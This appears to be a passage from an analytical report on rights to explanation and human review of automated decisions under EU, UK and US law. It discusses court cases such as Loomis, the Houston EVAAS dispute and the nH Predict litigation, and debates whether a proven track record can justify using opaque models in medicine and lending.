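Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes using a system's output. It applies to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring. The person affected can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". This wording helps when the model was not the real cause of the decision. If a distance rule removed a job applicant before the recruiter saw the shortlist, the rule was a main element of the decision, and explaining the model alone would not be enough.

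Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. It also does not cover diagnostic tools that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices, since those are not on the list of high-risk systems that Article 86 applies to.

Article 86's starting date is uncertain. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. But the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital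 Omnibus AI* also warns against assuming that every deadline was extended. On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. An employer could argue that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so no system yet legally counts as high-risk.

Under the amended text, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If an employer bought a hiring tool in 2026 and its design never changed significantly, applicants might therefore never gain rights under Article 86.

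Article 14, on human oversight, is among the postponed duties. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. It does not give the person affected by a decision a right to demand that an overseer use these powers in her case. The postponed duties also include keeping logs, which the organisation using the system must generally store for at least six months. Someone who complains after a year may therefore find that nobody can reconstruct what the system did.

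### The unfinished reform of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The campaign network EDRi objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft discussed by member states did not include the proposed weakening.

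The reform had not passed by late 2026, so Article 22 still applies in its original form. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Talks can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. On 10 November, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

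### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed it more than its neighbours have. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

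The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When organisations judge whether a person's involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far profiling produced the decision. An employee who approves every recommendation without reading it should not count as meaningful involvement. But the government can make regulations specifying that particular arrangements do or do not qualify, so what counts may change.

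British residents also keep the right to a copy of their data and to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. UK courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when interpreting this right, but they do not have to follow it because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit. A British applicant who wants to test a score is in much the same position as a European one, but it is less certain how much the company must tell her.

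### The United States

American law has no general right to an explanation, but its rules on credit refusals are decades old and apply whether a person or a machine decides. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses credit must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her only that she did not reach the required score is not enough.

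The regulation's official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The letter may list "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. Lenders may also choose how to select the reasons. They can, for example, compare the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. As with Shapley values, changing the comparison group can change the main reason, and either letter would be lawful.

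The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give accurate, specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex to interpret easily. Such guidance is easier to change than a regulation, and the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. However, the regulation itself requires lenders to give specific reasons, so that duty does not depend on the circulars.

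A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives the refused applicant better information for a challenge. She can get a free copy of the credit report the lender used and dispute false entries, which the credit bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. If she wins, the bureau corrects the report, but the Act does not require the lender to reconsider her application.

State laws fill some of the gaps. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets consumers question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and see the data behind it. If the data were wrong, they can have them corrected and the decision reevaluated. This comes closest to what a person with a false entry in her record needs. But the law exempts banks and much of the financial data that federal law already covers, so it would rarely help a loan applicant. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have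 had to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but the notice doesn't give applicants the information they need to check whether a rejection was justified. California's rules on access to the logic of automated decisions apply to existing systems from 1 January 2027.

### What human review requires

A right to human intervention does little to help an applicant if the reviewer sees only the score and the reasons the applicant already received. When radiologists at Urbanside, the hospital Lebovitz and colleagues studied, disagreed with their bone-age tool, they could only look again at the same two pictures. A loan officer who reviews a risk of 0.8 without access to the network, a corrected record or new facts is in a similar position.

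*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper expressly avoids interpreting the law. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and effective if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. It also lists assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much from human reviewers.

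A decision can be automated in effect even when a human supervises it. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the rating. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. Similarly, the legal question in *SCHUFA* is how strongly the lender relied on the score.

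Another assumption is that reviewers have authority. When an algorithm standardised British school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exams regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter the algorithm. The EDPS adds that even a reviewer with formal power may hesitate to use it for fear of being blamed if the system turns out to be right.

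Reviewers also cannot count on the software to send them difficult cases, because it may decide a case despite high uncertainty unless its developers have built in a way to hand it over. The EDPS wants systems to show a confidence level and give a clear rationale, so that the reviewer can judge whether the logic is sound. But a post-hoc rationale can look sound without describing what the model did.

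The EDPS defines good oversight by its results. This high standard is hard to apply to a single complaint, because one overturned refusal does not show that a reviewer improves decisions in general. An authority would need to know how often reviewers change a result and how often they are right. A lender cannot easily tell whether reviewers were right to uphold a refusal, because nobody sees whether the applicant would have repaid. It is easier to check whether the reviewer had what she needed to make a difference: time, the record, authority and a way to rerun the model. None of the rights in the table specifies all four.

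### Lawful explanations that cannot be checked

Several recent critics argue that an organisation can comply with the right to an explanation without helping the person who receives one. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". An explanation can contain too little, such as only the fact that an AI system was used, or too much, such as formulas and weights that the person cannot relate to her situation. He argues that a lender should also have to give a legal justification for its decision.

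A justification would give some applicants a better argument. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and only as far as necessary and proportionate. If a lender says that a recent house move raised the risk, the applicant could ask why the move counts as relevant information about their financial or economic circumstances. A justification would help less against an error in the data, because a lender could justify counting missed payments and still rely on one that was someone else's.

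The counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested is not always reliable. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that a counterfactual gives reliable information about the model's behaviour only if the new result holds across a range of changes, or if similar applicants get the same decision and the same suggested change. The applicant in the German Credit experiment could learn that the decision tree would have accepted a request for 1,382 instead of 1,344, and still not know whether it would accept 1,400.

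The paper proposes that lenders attach an "explanation card" stating the conditions under which the counterfactual holds. In one example, the card tells an applicant that the approval stands as long as she increases her savings sufficiently and does not open a checking account. A lender that has the model can add this easily, and it makes a counterfactual much safer to use for recourse. But the card describes only what the model would do, so an applicant could understand it perfectly and still not know whether the refusal was correct.

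In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) goes further. He regards post-hoc explanations as too unreliable to identify or overturn unfair decisions, and would allow full automation only with interpretable models. He would also ban full automation for predictions that depend on what people choose to do, such as whether they will repay a car loan. His objection to post-hoc explanations is strong where the explanation is the only evidence. But an applicant who proves that an entry in her file is false and gets the model rerun on the corrected file doesn't need a faithful explanation of the network. Under the proposed ban, she would still face a prediction, because a human loan officer also has to guess whether she will repay.

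How much the rights help depends on what evidence the person needs. European law works fairly well for someone whose data contain an error, because she can see the data and have them corrected. Someone with a relevant fact that the model never received, such as a stay in hospital, can present it to a human reviewer, but its effect depends on the reviewer. No law in the table requires a lender to count how many equally good models would have approved an applicant, though Freiesleben and colleagues regard that count as evidence for a challenge. A person who suspects discrimination depends on the organisation to pick a counterfactual that reveals it. Huang and Grote note that counterfactuals are easy to produce and do not require anyone to open the black box, which also explains why organisations like to offer them.

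There is still a good case for the rights as drafted. Most people could not use a formula, and the Court was right that sending one would not explain anything to them. A bank can give every customer a short explanation, a copy of the data and a person to complain to. Broad words such as "meaningful" also let courts raise the standard as methods improve, whereas a statute that prescribed Shapley values in 2016 would now require a method with known faults. Górski himself reports that legal duties are among the main reasons financial institutions adopt rules on explanation, and that their motivation drops sharply without such duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts these rights with the law in India, where it finds no such right.

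The strongest argument for the European right is its purpose. The Court held that people should get information about an automated decision mainly so that they can respond to it and contest it effectively. An applicant given one unhelpful counterfactual can therefore argue that it fails this purpose, and ask a court to order the lender to disclose what the result would be with her corrected data. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not guarantee that she would succeed, but it allows a judge to examine the material the company wants to keep secret before deciding.

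## What has happened when people challenged automated decisions?

People who challenge an automated decision tend to win if they can get evidence of how the system behaved, and lose otherwise. Stewart found this pattern in 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025, collected to support the proposed right to query models. The disputes concern jobs, housing, health care, policing, benefits, credit and online platforms, and 120 had ended.

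| Claimant's access to evidence | Won | Lost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Claimants with full or partial access to information about the system won 101 of 109 cases. Full access means they had the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. Partial access means they had only outputs or general patterns. A win can be a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

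One successful challenge began when an applicant rejected by iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, tested its software without anyone's permission. The applicant applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused the company of programming the software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The alleged rule was a simple age limit that a programmer could have written in one line of code. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

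The quality of the explanation people received made almost no difference. Claimants with access to evidence won 94% of the time, with or without a detailed explanation. The four who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence all lost. That is a small group, though, and when nearly everyone with access wins, a good explanation can't raise the win rate much.

### How far the survey can be trusted

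Stewart says the gap between 93% and 9% almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they cannot prove, and claimants who obtain documents and find nothing wrong may drop the case. A judge may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Government agencies, which choose their cases and can demand records, had access in all their resolved cases.

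The definition of partial access adds to the gap. In borderline cases, claimants counted as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised people over 50, and as having none if they could say only that the system was biased. But people can form a specific suspicion without seeing any evidence, and a specific claim is more likely to succeed whether or not the claimant has access.

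Stewart did all the coding alone. Stewart recoded 50 cases after two weeks and gave 47 the same access rating, which shows consistency but not that someone else would have agreed. Some of the ratings are open to doubt. All six losses rated as having full access are lawsuits against online platforms such as Google and Facebook, and Stewart attributes the losses to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. But all six failed when judges had looked only at the complaint, before the two sides exchanged documents. The claimants had described the recommendation software in detail, but no court had given them access to it.

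Many of the wins also did not come from a person contesting a decision. Epic's sepsis model is listed as a success because outsiders managed to test it, although no patient had an alert reversed. Another listed win is a regulator's action over hidden fees on a food-delivery app. The text reports 10 losses without access, but the case list contains 13, including three that the text describes as losses with access.

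Correcting that count would give one win in 14, so the direction of the result would not change. It is hard to win without evidence. We can't tell from the survey how many of the losing claimants would have won with better access.

### Loomis and the secret weights

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

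Loomis could see his scores, his criminal record and the answers recorded for him on the questionnaire, but not how COMPAS weighted the record and answers. Its maker, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the questions and answers for mistakes, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using risk scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required reports containing the scores to carry warnings, including one that the scoring method is a trade secret. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

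Checking the answers would have revealed a false entry, like the missed payment that belongs to someone else, but not a badly chosen weight or a mistake in the calculation. The warnings don't solve this problem, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know whether this one is.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the COMPAS violence score as a weighted sum of five things: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and past failures to follow rules. COMPAS was not a deep network, and only the weights in this calculation were secret. If Loomis had been given them with the values entered for him, an expert could have recalculated that score in a few minutes.

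Stewart writes that the court acknowledged the opacity of COMPAS as "a significant problem". The phrase comes from a separate opinion by Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who used it to describe the court's own lack of understanding of the tool. She thought the court was wrong to refuse Northpointe's request to submit a brief. Stewart also lists Loomis as having had no access to evidence, but he had his scores and most of what went into them, so by the survey's own definition his case seems to be a loss with partial access.

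### The Houston teachers

A year later, teachers in Houston, Texas, were much more successful in challenging a formula that was just as secret. Their school district rated them with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has raised pupils' test results beyond what their earlier results would predict. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs.

The teachers received their scores but not the equations, code and assumptions needed to check them. SAS claimed these as trade secrets and withheld them from the district too. EVAAS was a conventional statistical model, not a deep network, but it was harder to check than COMPAS because it estimated all the teachers' scores together. The district admitted that it would not promptly correct one teacher's score, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's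 score. Judge Stephen Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". A candidate on a ranked shortlist has a similar difficulty because their rank depends on other people's files.

In May 2017 Smith ruled that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected their other constitutional claims, including the argument that it was irrational to use the scores at all. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He reasoned that when a public body wants to make such decisions with a secret formula, the remedy is to stop the policy and let the formula stay secret. The district settled that October. It agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified, and paid $237,000 towards the legal costs.

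No court ever found that a particular teacher's score was wrong. Smith's reasoning did not require such a finding, because it was enough that nobody outside SAS could check the scores. Of the arguments made in these disputes, this is the most useful to someone challenging a black box, but it relies on the constitutional duty of American public bodies to follow a fair procedure, which does not bind private banks or employers. The score also mattered more in Houston, where it could be the main reason a teacher's career ended, than in Wisconsin, where the court believed that Loomis would have received the same sentence without COMPAS.

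Stewart's list does not include the Houston case. Counting it as a win without access would have raised the number of such wins from one to two.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used software called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. It used the software for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of public health insurance for older people. Patients learned that their coverage was ending, often against their doctors' advice, but not what part the prediction had played. In a lawsuit over nH Predict, the patients' families want to know how closely employees followed the software.

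UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a "care-support tool" and says that it does not decide coverage. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* recounts the news site STAT's finding that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the software's predictions. If so, an employee may have signed every decision with almost no freedom to depart from the prediction.

The families sued in Minnesota in 2023. In 2025 the court dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, under which clinical staff or physicians would make the decisions. According to Cofone, the company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose. In March 2026 the court ordered it to hand over policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on how its internal AI review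 board works.

These documents are more useful for the contract claim than source code would be. Unlike the code, a performance record could show that a manager reprimanded a nurse for approving two more days than the software predicted. Public accounts of the case do not establish whether nH Predict is a deep network, but that hardly matters for this claim. The order decides what the families may see, but not whether the denials were wrong.

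The best-known figures in the case are the lawsuit's allegations that UnitedHealth reversed about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed, but that fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean fewer than 200 appeals and at most about 180 reversals, with more than 99,800 denials left unchallenged. Cofone's conclusion that the system was producing errors at scale is plausible, but the 90% reversal rate cannot be assumed to hold for the unchallenged denials, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases. Even if only one in ten of the unchallenged denials was wrong, there would be almost 10,000 wrong denials, over 50 times the number corrected on appeal.

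A US Senate investigation also found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the system went live. The rise was a good reason to investigate, though it does not by itself prove that the extra denials were wrong or that the software caused them. Anyone with the company's records could have calculated the rise without knowing how the model worked. Cofone says UnitedHealth resisted disclosure because it would have revealed what the system was doing, but the order does not establish the company's motive.

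### Eightfold and the applicants who never saw a score

Loomis and the Houston teachers at least knew their scores. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, a California company whose software helps large employers sort applications. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants, rates each one from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed in the job, and gives the rating to the employer without telling the applicant about it.

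The applicants began with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that lets Americans see and dispute their credit files, rather than a demand for the algorithm. They argue that Eightfold's ratings are consumer reports under the act. If a court agrees, an employer would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and they could dispute false entries. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it works with data that candidates share and its customers provide. Where the data came from could matter a good deal, because a supplier that only processes an employer's own files has a reasonable argument that it is not a reporting agency.

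Eightfold advertises its product as deep learning, so this is the clearest case here of a system that would be hard to interpret even if the company published it. The applicants are asking for notice that a report exists, a copy of it and a way to correct it, none of which requires interpreting the network. Winning these would help an applicant whose file lists a job she never held, but it would help less if her file were accurate and the network underrated her, because the Act does not entitle her to the model's weights or a new ranking.

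### The applicant who built his own copy

Chad Markey, a medical student, suspected that a screening tool called Cortex was behind his rejections from residency programmes, the hospital posts in which new American doctors train, and tried to get evidence by building a version of it himself. About 1,500 programmes use Cortex. Markey had applied to 82 and received a run of rejections despite good grades and at least ten published papers. Futurism's *AI Appears to Be Trapping Certain Job Applicants in a Limbo*, which summarises a WIRED report, explains that his record listed three leaves of absence as "voluntary", although he had taken them because of a severe autoimmune disease.

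According to the employment-law blog Labor Days, Markey used AI coding assistants to build a system like the one described in patents held by the tool's maker, Thalamus, then ran 6,000 invented applicants through it. His system rated applications much higher when they described a leave in accurate medical terms than when they attributed it to "personal reasons". He also formally requested his data under New Hampshire's privacy law. Thalamus denies that its AI scored or ranked him in that application cycle.

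Markey's experiment shows that a system built in one of the ways the patents allow can penalise a harmless choice of words. It does not prove what Cortex did to him, although Labor Days treats it as proof. Companies patent methods they never use, and a patent does not contain the numbers that training produces, so Cortex and the copy could rate the same person differently. The experiment's result may also depend on how Markey invented his 6,000 applicants.

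Even a perfect copy of Cortex would not show that a programme had used a score to reject him. Five of the 82 programmes told WIRED that they did not use Cortex, but this does not establish how many of the other 77 did or what their staff looked at. The best evidence would come from Thalamus and the programmes. Thalamus could use its logs to show that it had calculated no score for him. If it had calculated one, it could run his real file through the version of the software that scored him, changing only the description of the leave.

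The experiment was still worth doing because it turned a vague suspicion into a precise question for the company. Under Stewart's rule for borderline cases, that might count as partial access, even though Markey had never seen any output from Cortex.

Other applicants may have a simpler complaint. An editorial in the medical journal *The Laryngoscope* reported that Cortex had displayed incorrect grades. Thalamus's chief executive told WIRED that this was a display problem that occurred when users clicked too quickly. An applicant can prove such an error with a transcript, whatever software is used. Thalamus says that one Cortex feature uses a large language model, which is a type of deep network, to spot interest in an academic career, but Markey suspected a different feature.

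### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Unlike these people, most people don't challenge decisions, and one experiment suggests that explanations can make them less inclined to. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports their average answers on a seven-point scale.

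| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

Explanations also raised people's confidence that the process was reliable, from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to people feeling that the court had respected them.

They see this as a gain in legitimacy, and it may be one. Some people who lose a case appeal only because nobody has explained the decision to them. An explanation that persuades them to accept a sound decision saves them money and worry, and leaves the courts more time for stronger appeals.

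But the participants had no way to tell whether the imagined ruling was correct, so they cannot have become less inclined to appeal because they recognised a sound decision. An explanation of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, even though it contained nothing about how the AI had reached its recommendation in their case. That was nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the recommendation itself. A bank or an insurer could likewise reduce complaints by courteously explaining a wrong decision.

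The study measured what people said they would do about an imaginary case, and even those who received an explanation were on average slightly inclined to appeal. People facing a real loss and a lawyer's bill might respond differently. To find out whether explanations help people decide when to appeal, researchers would have to give them a mixture of correct and incorrect decisions, with evidence in the file that could expose the incorrect ones. Explanations would be helping if they reduced appeals only against the correct decisions, but if they reduced appeals against both kinds equally, more of the mistakes would go uncorrected.

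## Is proof that a system is reliable enough, even if nobody can trace it?

If an explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong decision, it may be better to ask for evidence that the system is usually right. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes two positions. On the Validation View, clinicians may use an opaque system's output if the system has passed safety and reliability tests like those required for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, they also need an explanation of why the system produced that output.

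### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Holm reports that defenders of validation compare opaque software with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. The justification for using such a drug is evidence that patients do better with it, ideally from a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance and compares the results.

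A plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. They could have explained this reasoning clearly to any patient, but trials eventually showed that it was false. Insisting on explanations can also mean choosing a less accurate system. If a hospital chooses a readable model that is right in 92 of 100 cases over an opaque one that is right in 95, three more patients in every hundred get a wrong result.

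Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this idea into a general account of when people may believe an opaque output, called computational reliabilism. In their example, software calculates doses of chemotherapy. Hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose if the software is a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time, even if they cannot follow the calculation. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is:

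- tests that compare its outputs with known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result depends on an arbitrary simplification in the model
- the record of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgment of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency tools don't remove the problem of opacity, because the tools may be opaque too. A doctor shown a heat map of a network's decision still needs some reason to believe the heat map. This is a good objection to post-hoc methods such as LIME, but it is weaker against a scorecard with 20 published weights, which needs no second program to explain it, or against deleting one entry and running the model again, which tests the model directly. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as one more sign of reliability, though not a sufficient one.

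### Finding the five errors

A model that is right in 95 of 100 cases is wrong in five, and its track record does not show which five. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows cancer, and a doctor working alone is right in 80 of the same cases. If the model's mistakes and the doctor's are unrelated, the 100 cases divide as follows.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
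| Model right | 76 | 19 |
| Model wrong | 4 | 1 |

The doctor and the model disagree in 23 cases, and the model is right in 19 of them. If she knows only their two track records, she should therefore follow the model every time, which gives 95 correct answers. Choosing the right side in every disagreement would give 99, but she cannot tell from the track records when to overrule the model. In the one case where both are wrong, they agree, so she has no warning.

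Drug trials have the same limitation, since they can show that a drug helps most patients without showing which patients it won't help. But a doctor who prescribes lithium can measure its level in the blood, watch the patient's mood and change the treatment. If a model wrongly labels a scan as clear and the doctor accepts the result, the mistake may stay hidden until the cancer has grown.

For the person affected by a decision, overall accuracy may also be the wrong number. Suppose a lender's model decides 100 applications, approving 90 and refusing ten, and gets 95 right. If all five mistakes are refusals, half of the refused applicants should have got the loan. A refused applicant who hears that the model is "95% accurate" may conclude that her refusal was almost certainly correct, when there was a 50% chance it was wrong.

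### Arguing with a recommendation

In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) hope that doctors will find more of the errors if they can see how a model reached its recommendation. By critical engagement they mean that a doctor treats the model somewhat like a colleague, examining its reasons and then keeping or changing her own judgment. In their main example, a doctor prefers treatment X and the model recommends treatment Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into this, discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked and changes her mind. If she had found that the model was wrong to link the condition to ethnicity, she could have rejected its advice.

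With a black box, the same doctor must either keep to treatment X, knowing it is more likely to be wrong, or switch to Y, abandoning her own judgment without learning what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues think this threatens her integrity, and it also leaves her with little to tell the patient except that the software advised it.

But seeing reasons helps only if the doctor can tell good ones from bad ones. In the example of the 100 cases, suppose the reasons let her correct three of the model's errors but also lead her to reject two of its 19 correct recommendations. She gets 96 cases right, one more than if she always followed the model. If she rejects six of the 19, she gets only 92 right. Because the model's advice is right far more often than it is wrong, the reasons have to be very informative to be worth using. In experiments so far, explanations have done little to help doctors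 reject wrong advice.

Lim and colleagues also count a model as transparent only if people can understand it directly or if a second model describes its workings accurately. Many current explanations do not meet this condition, and Lim and colleagues accept that meeting it may be impossible for the black boxes most worth using. They also assume that a highly accurate model's reasoning is worth learning from. The pneumonia network is a counterexample, because part of its success came from recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, which would teach a doctor nothing about pneumonia.

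A doctor can easily read too much into a model's reason for a recommendation. In an example from Lim and colleagues, a model recommends palliative care to a patient partly because he likes badminton. They suggest that badminton may stand for an active lifestyle, which the doctor could discuss with him. That conversation may be useful, but the active lifestyle is the doctor's guess about the model. Holm describes a similar problem with heat maps, which show the area that influenced a model's output but not what in that area mattered. Clinicians are likely to assume that the output was based on whatever they would have noticed there.

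Lim and colleagues treat transparency as a benefit, not a requirement. They say hospitals should weigh it against accuracy and speed, and that it may count for less in an emergency. They cite a study of children in cardiac arrest in which each extra minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%.

### What a track record assumes

A track record covers one version of a system, used in one place on one group of people. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, software that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A tablet contains the same chemical in both cities, but a model's performance also depends on how each hospital keeps its records. The same score can mean different things in different hospitals, as with Epic's second sepsis model.

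Using a model can also change the results that later tests measure. If nurses promptly treat every patient a model flags for sepsis, some will never develop it, and a later review may count those correct warnings as false alarms.

An average can also hide poor results for a minority. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, discusses a Copenhagen tool that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. It was built on a Danish language model and had limitations with callers who had a dialect or accent or did not speak Danish. If 90 of 100 calls were in standard Danish, and a tool was right about 88 of those and seven of the other ten, its overall accuracy would be 95%. That average would combine an accuracy of about 98% for speakers of standard Danish with 70% for everyone else.

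Risk scores need a separate check, called calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people with a score of 20% turn out to have the condition. Suppose 1,000 patients have a sepsis score of 20% and 200 of them develop sepsis, including 162 of the 900 without diabetes and 38 of the 100 with it. The score matches the overall rate, but the true risk is 18% for patients without diabetes and 38% for those with it. The score is therefore about right for most patients but only about half the true risk for those with diabetes.

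Testing each group separately can reveal such errors, but only if somebody thinks of the group and it contains enough people. In *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) invent a realistic case that a test could miss. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feeling unwell and slightly confused. The software rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic shock. She takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and the model relies heavily on a fast pulse as a sign of sepsis.

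A doctor who knew how much the pulse mattered to the score could have discounted the low rating immediately. A warning that the model was unreliable for people on beta-blockers would also have worked, but only if the hospital already knew about the problem. Because the case is invented, it is not evidence of how often this happens.

Proving that a system is reliable also requires finding out which of its outputs were right. A lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it may have a long track record for approvals and almost none for refusals, which are the decisions people want to challenge. It could fill the gap by lending, as an experiment, to some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

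A reliable tool may not improve the decisions of the people who use it. On recorded calls, the Copenhagen tool recognised cardiac arrests faster than dispatchers did and missed fewer of them. But in a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers who received no alerts. Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have contributed, but notes that nobody has studied the reasons. The tool's false alarms may also have led dispatchers to ignore it.

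### Are people any easier to question?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that the demand for transparency may hold software to an unrealistically high standard. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too. A radiologist cannot describe everything in her brain that made a shadow look like a tumour, and she may have thought of her reasons afterwards. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that one team of researchers thinks people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

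According to Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the argument's premises are that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Even if people are as opaque as software, that alone does not make proof of reliability enough. If a bank's staff and its model are both hard to question, a customer can reasonably want both to be easier to question. The model may also be more worrying, because one loan officer's odd habits affect only that officer's customers, while a bank that uses the same faulty model everywhere repeats its mistakes in every branch.

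Whether people and models are equally opaque depends on what someone wants to find out. Ibrahim and Hudson point out that human decisions, however imperfect, can be questioned. If a loan officer says she refused an applicant because of a missed payment, the applicant can prove the payment was made and ask whether the refusal still stands. This can work even if the missed payment was not the officer's real reason, because she then has to defend the refusal on other grounds or withdraw it. She can also consider a fact, such as a hospital stay, that the model has no input for.

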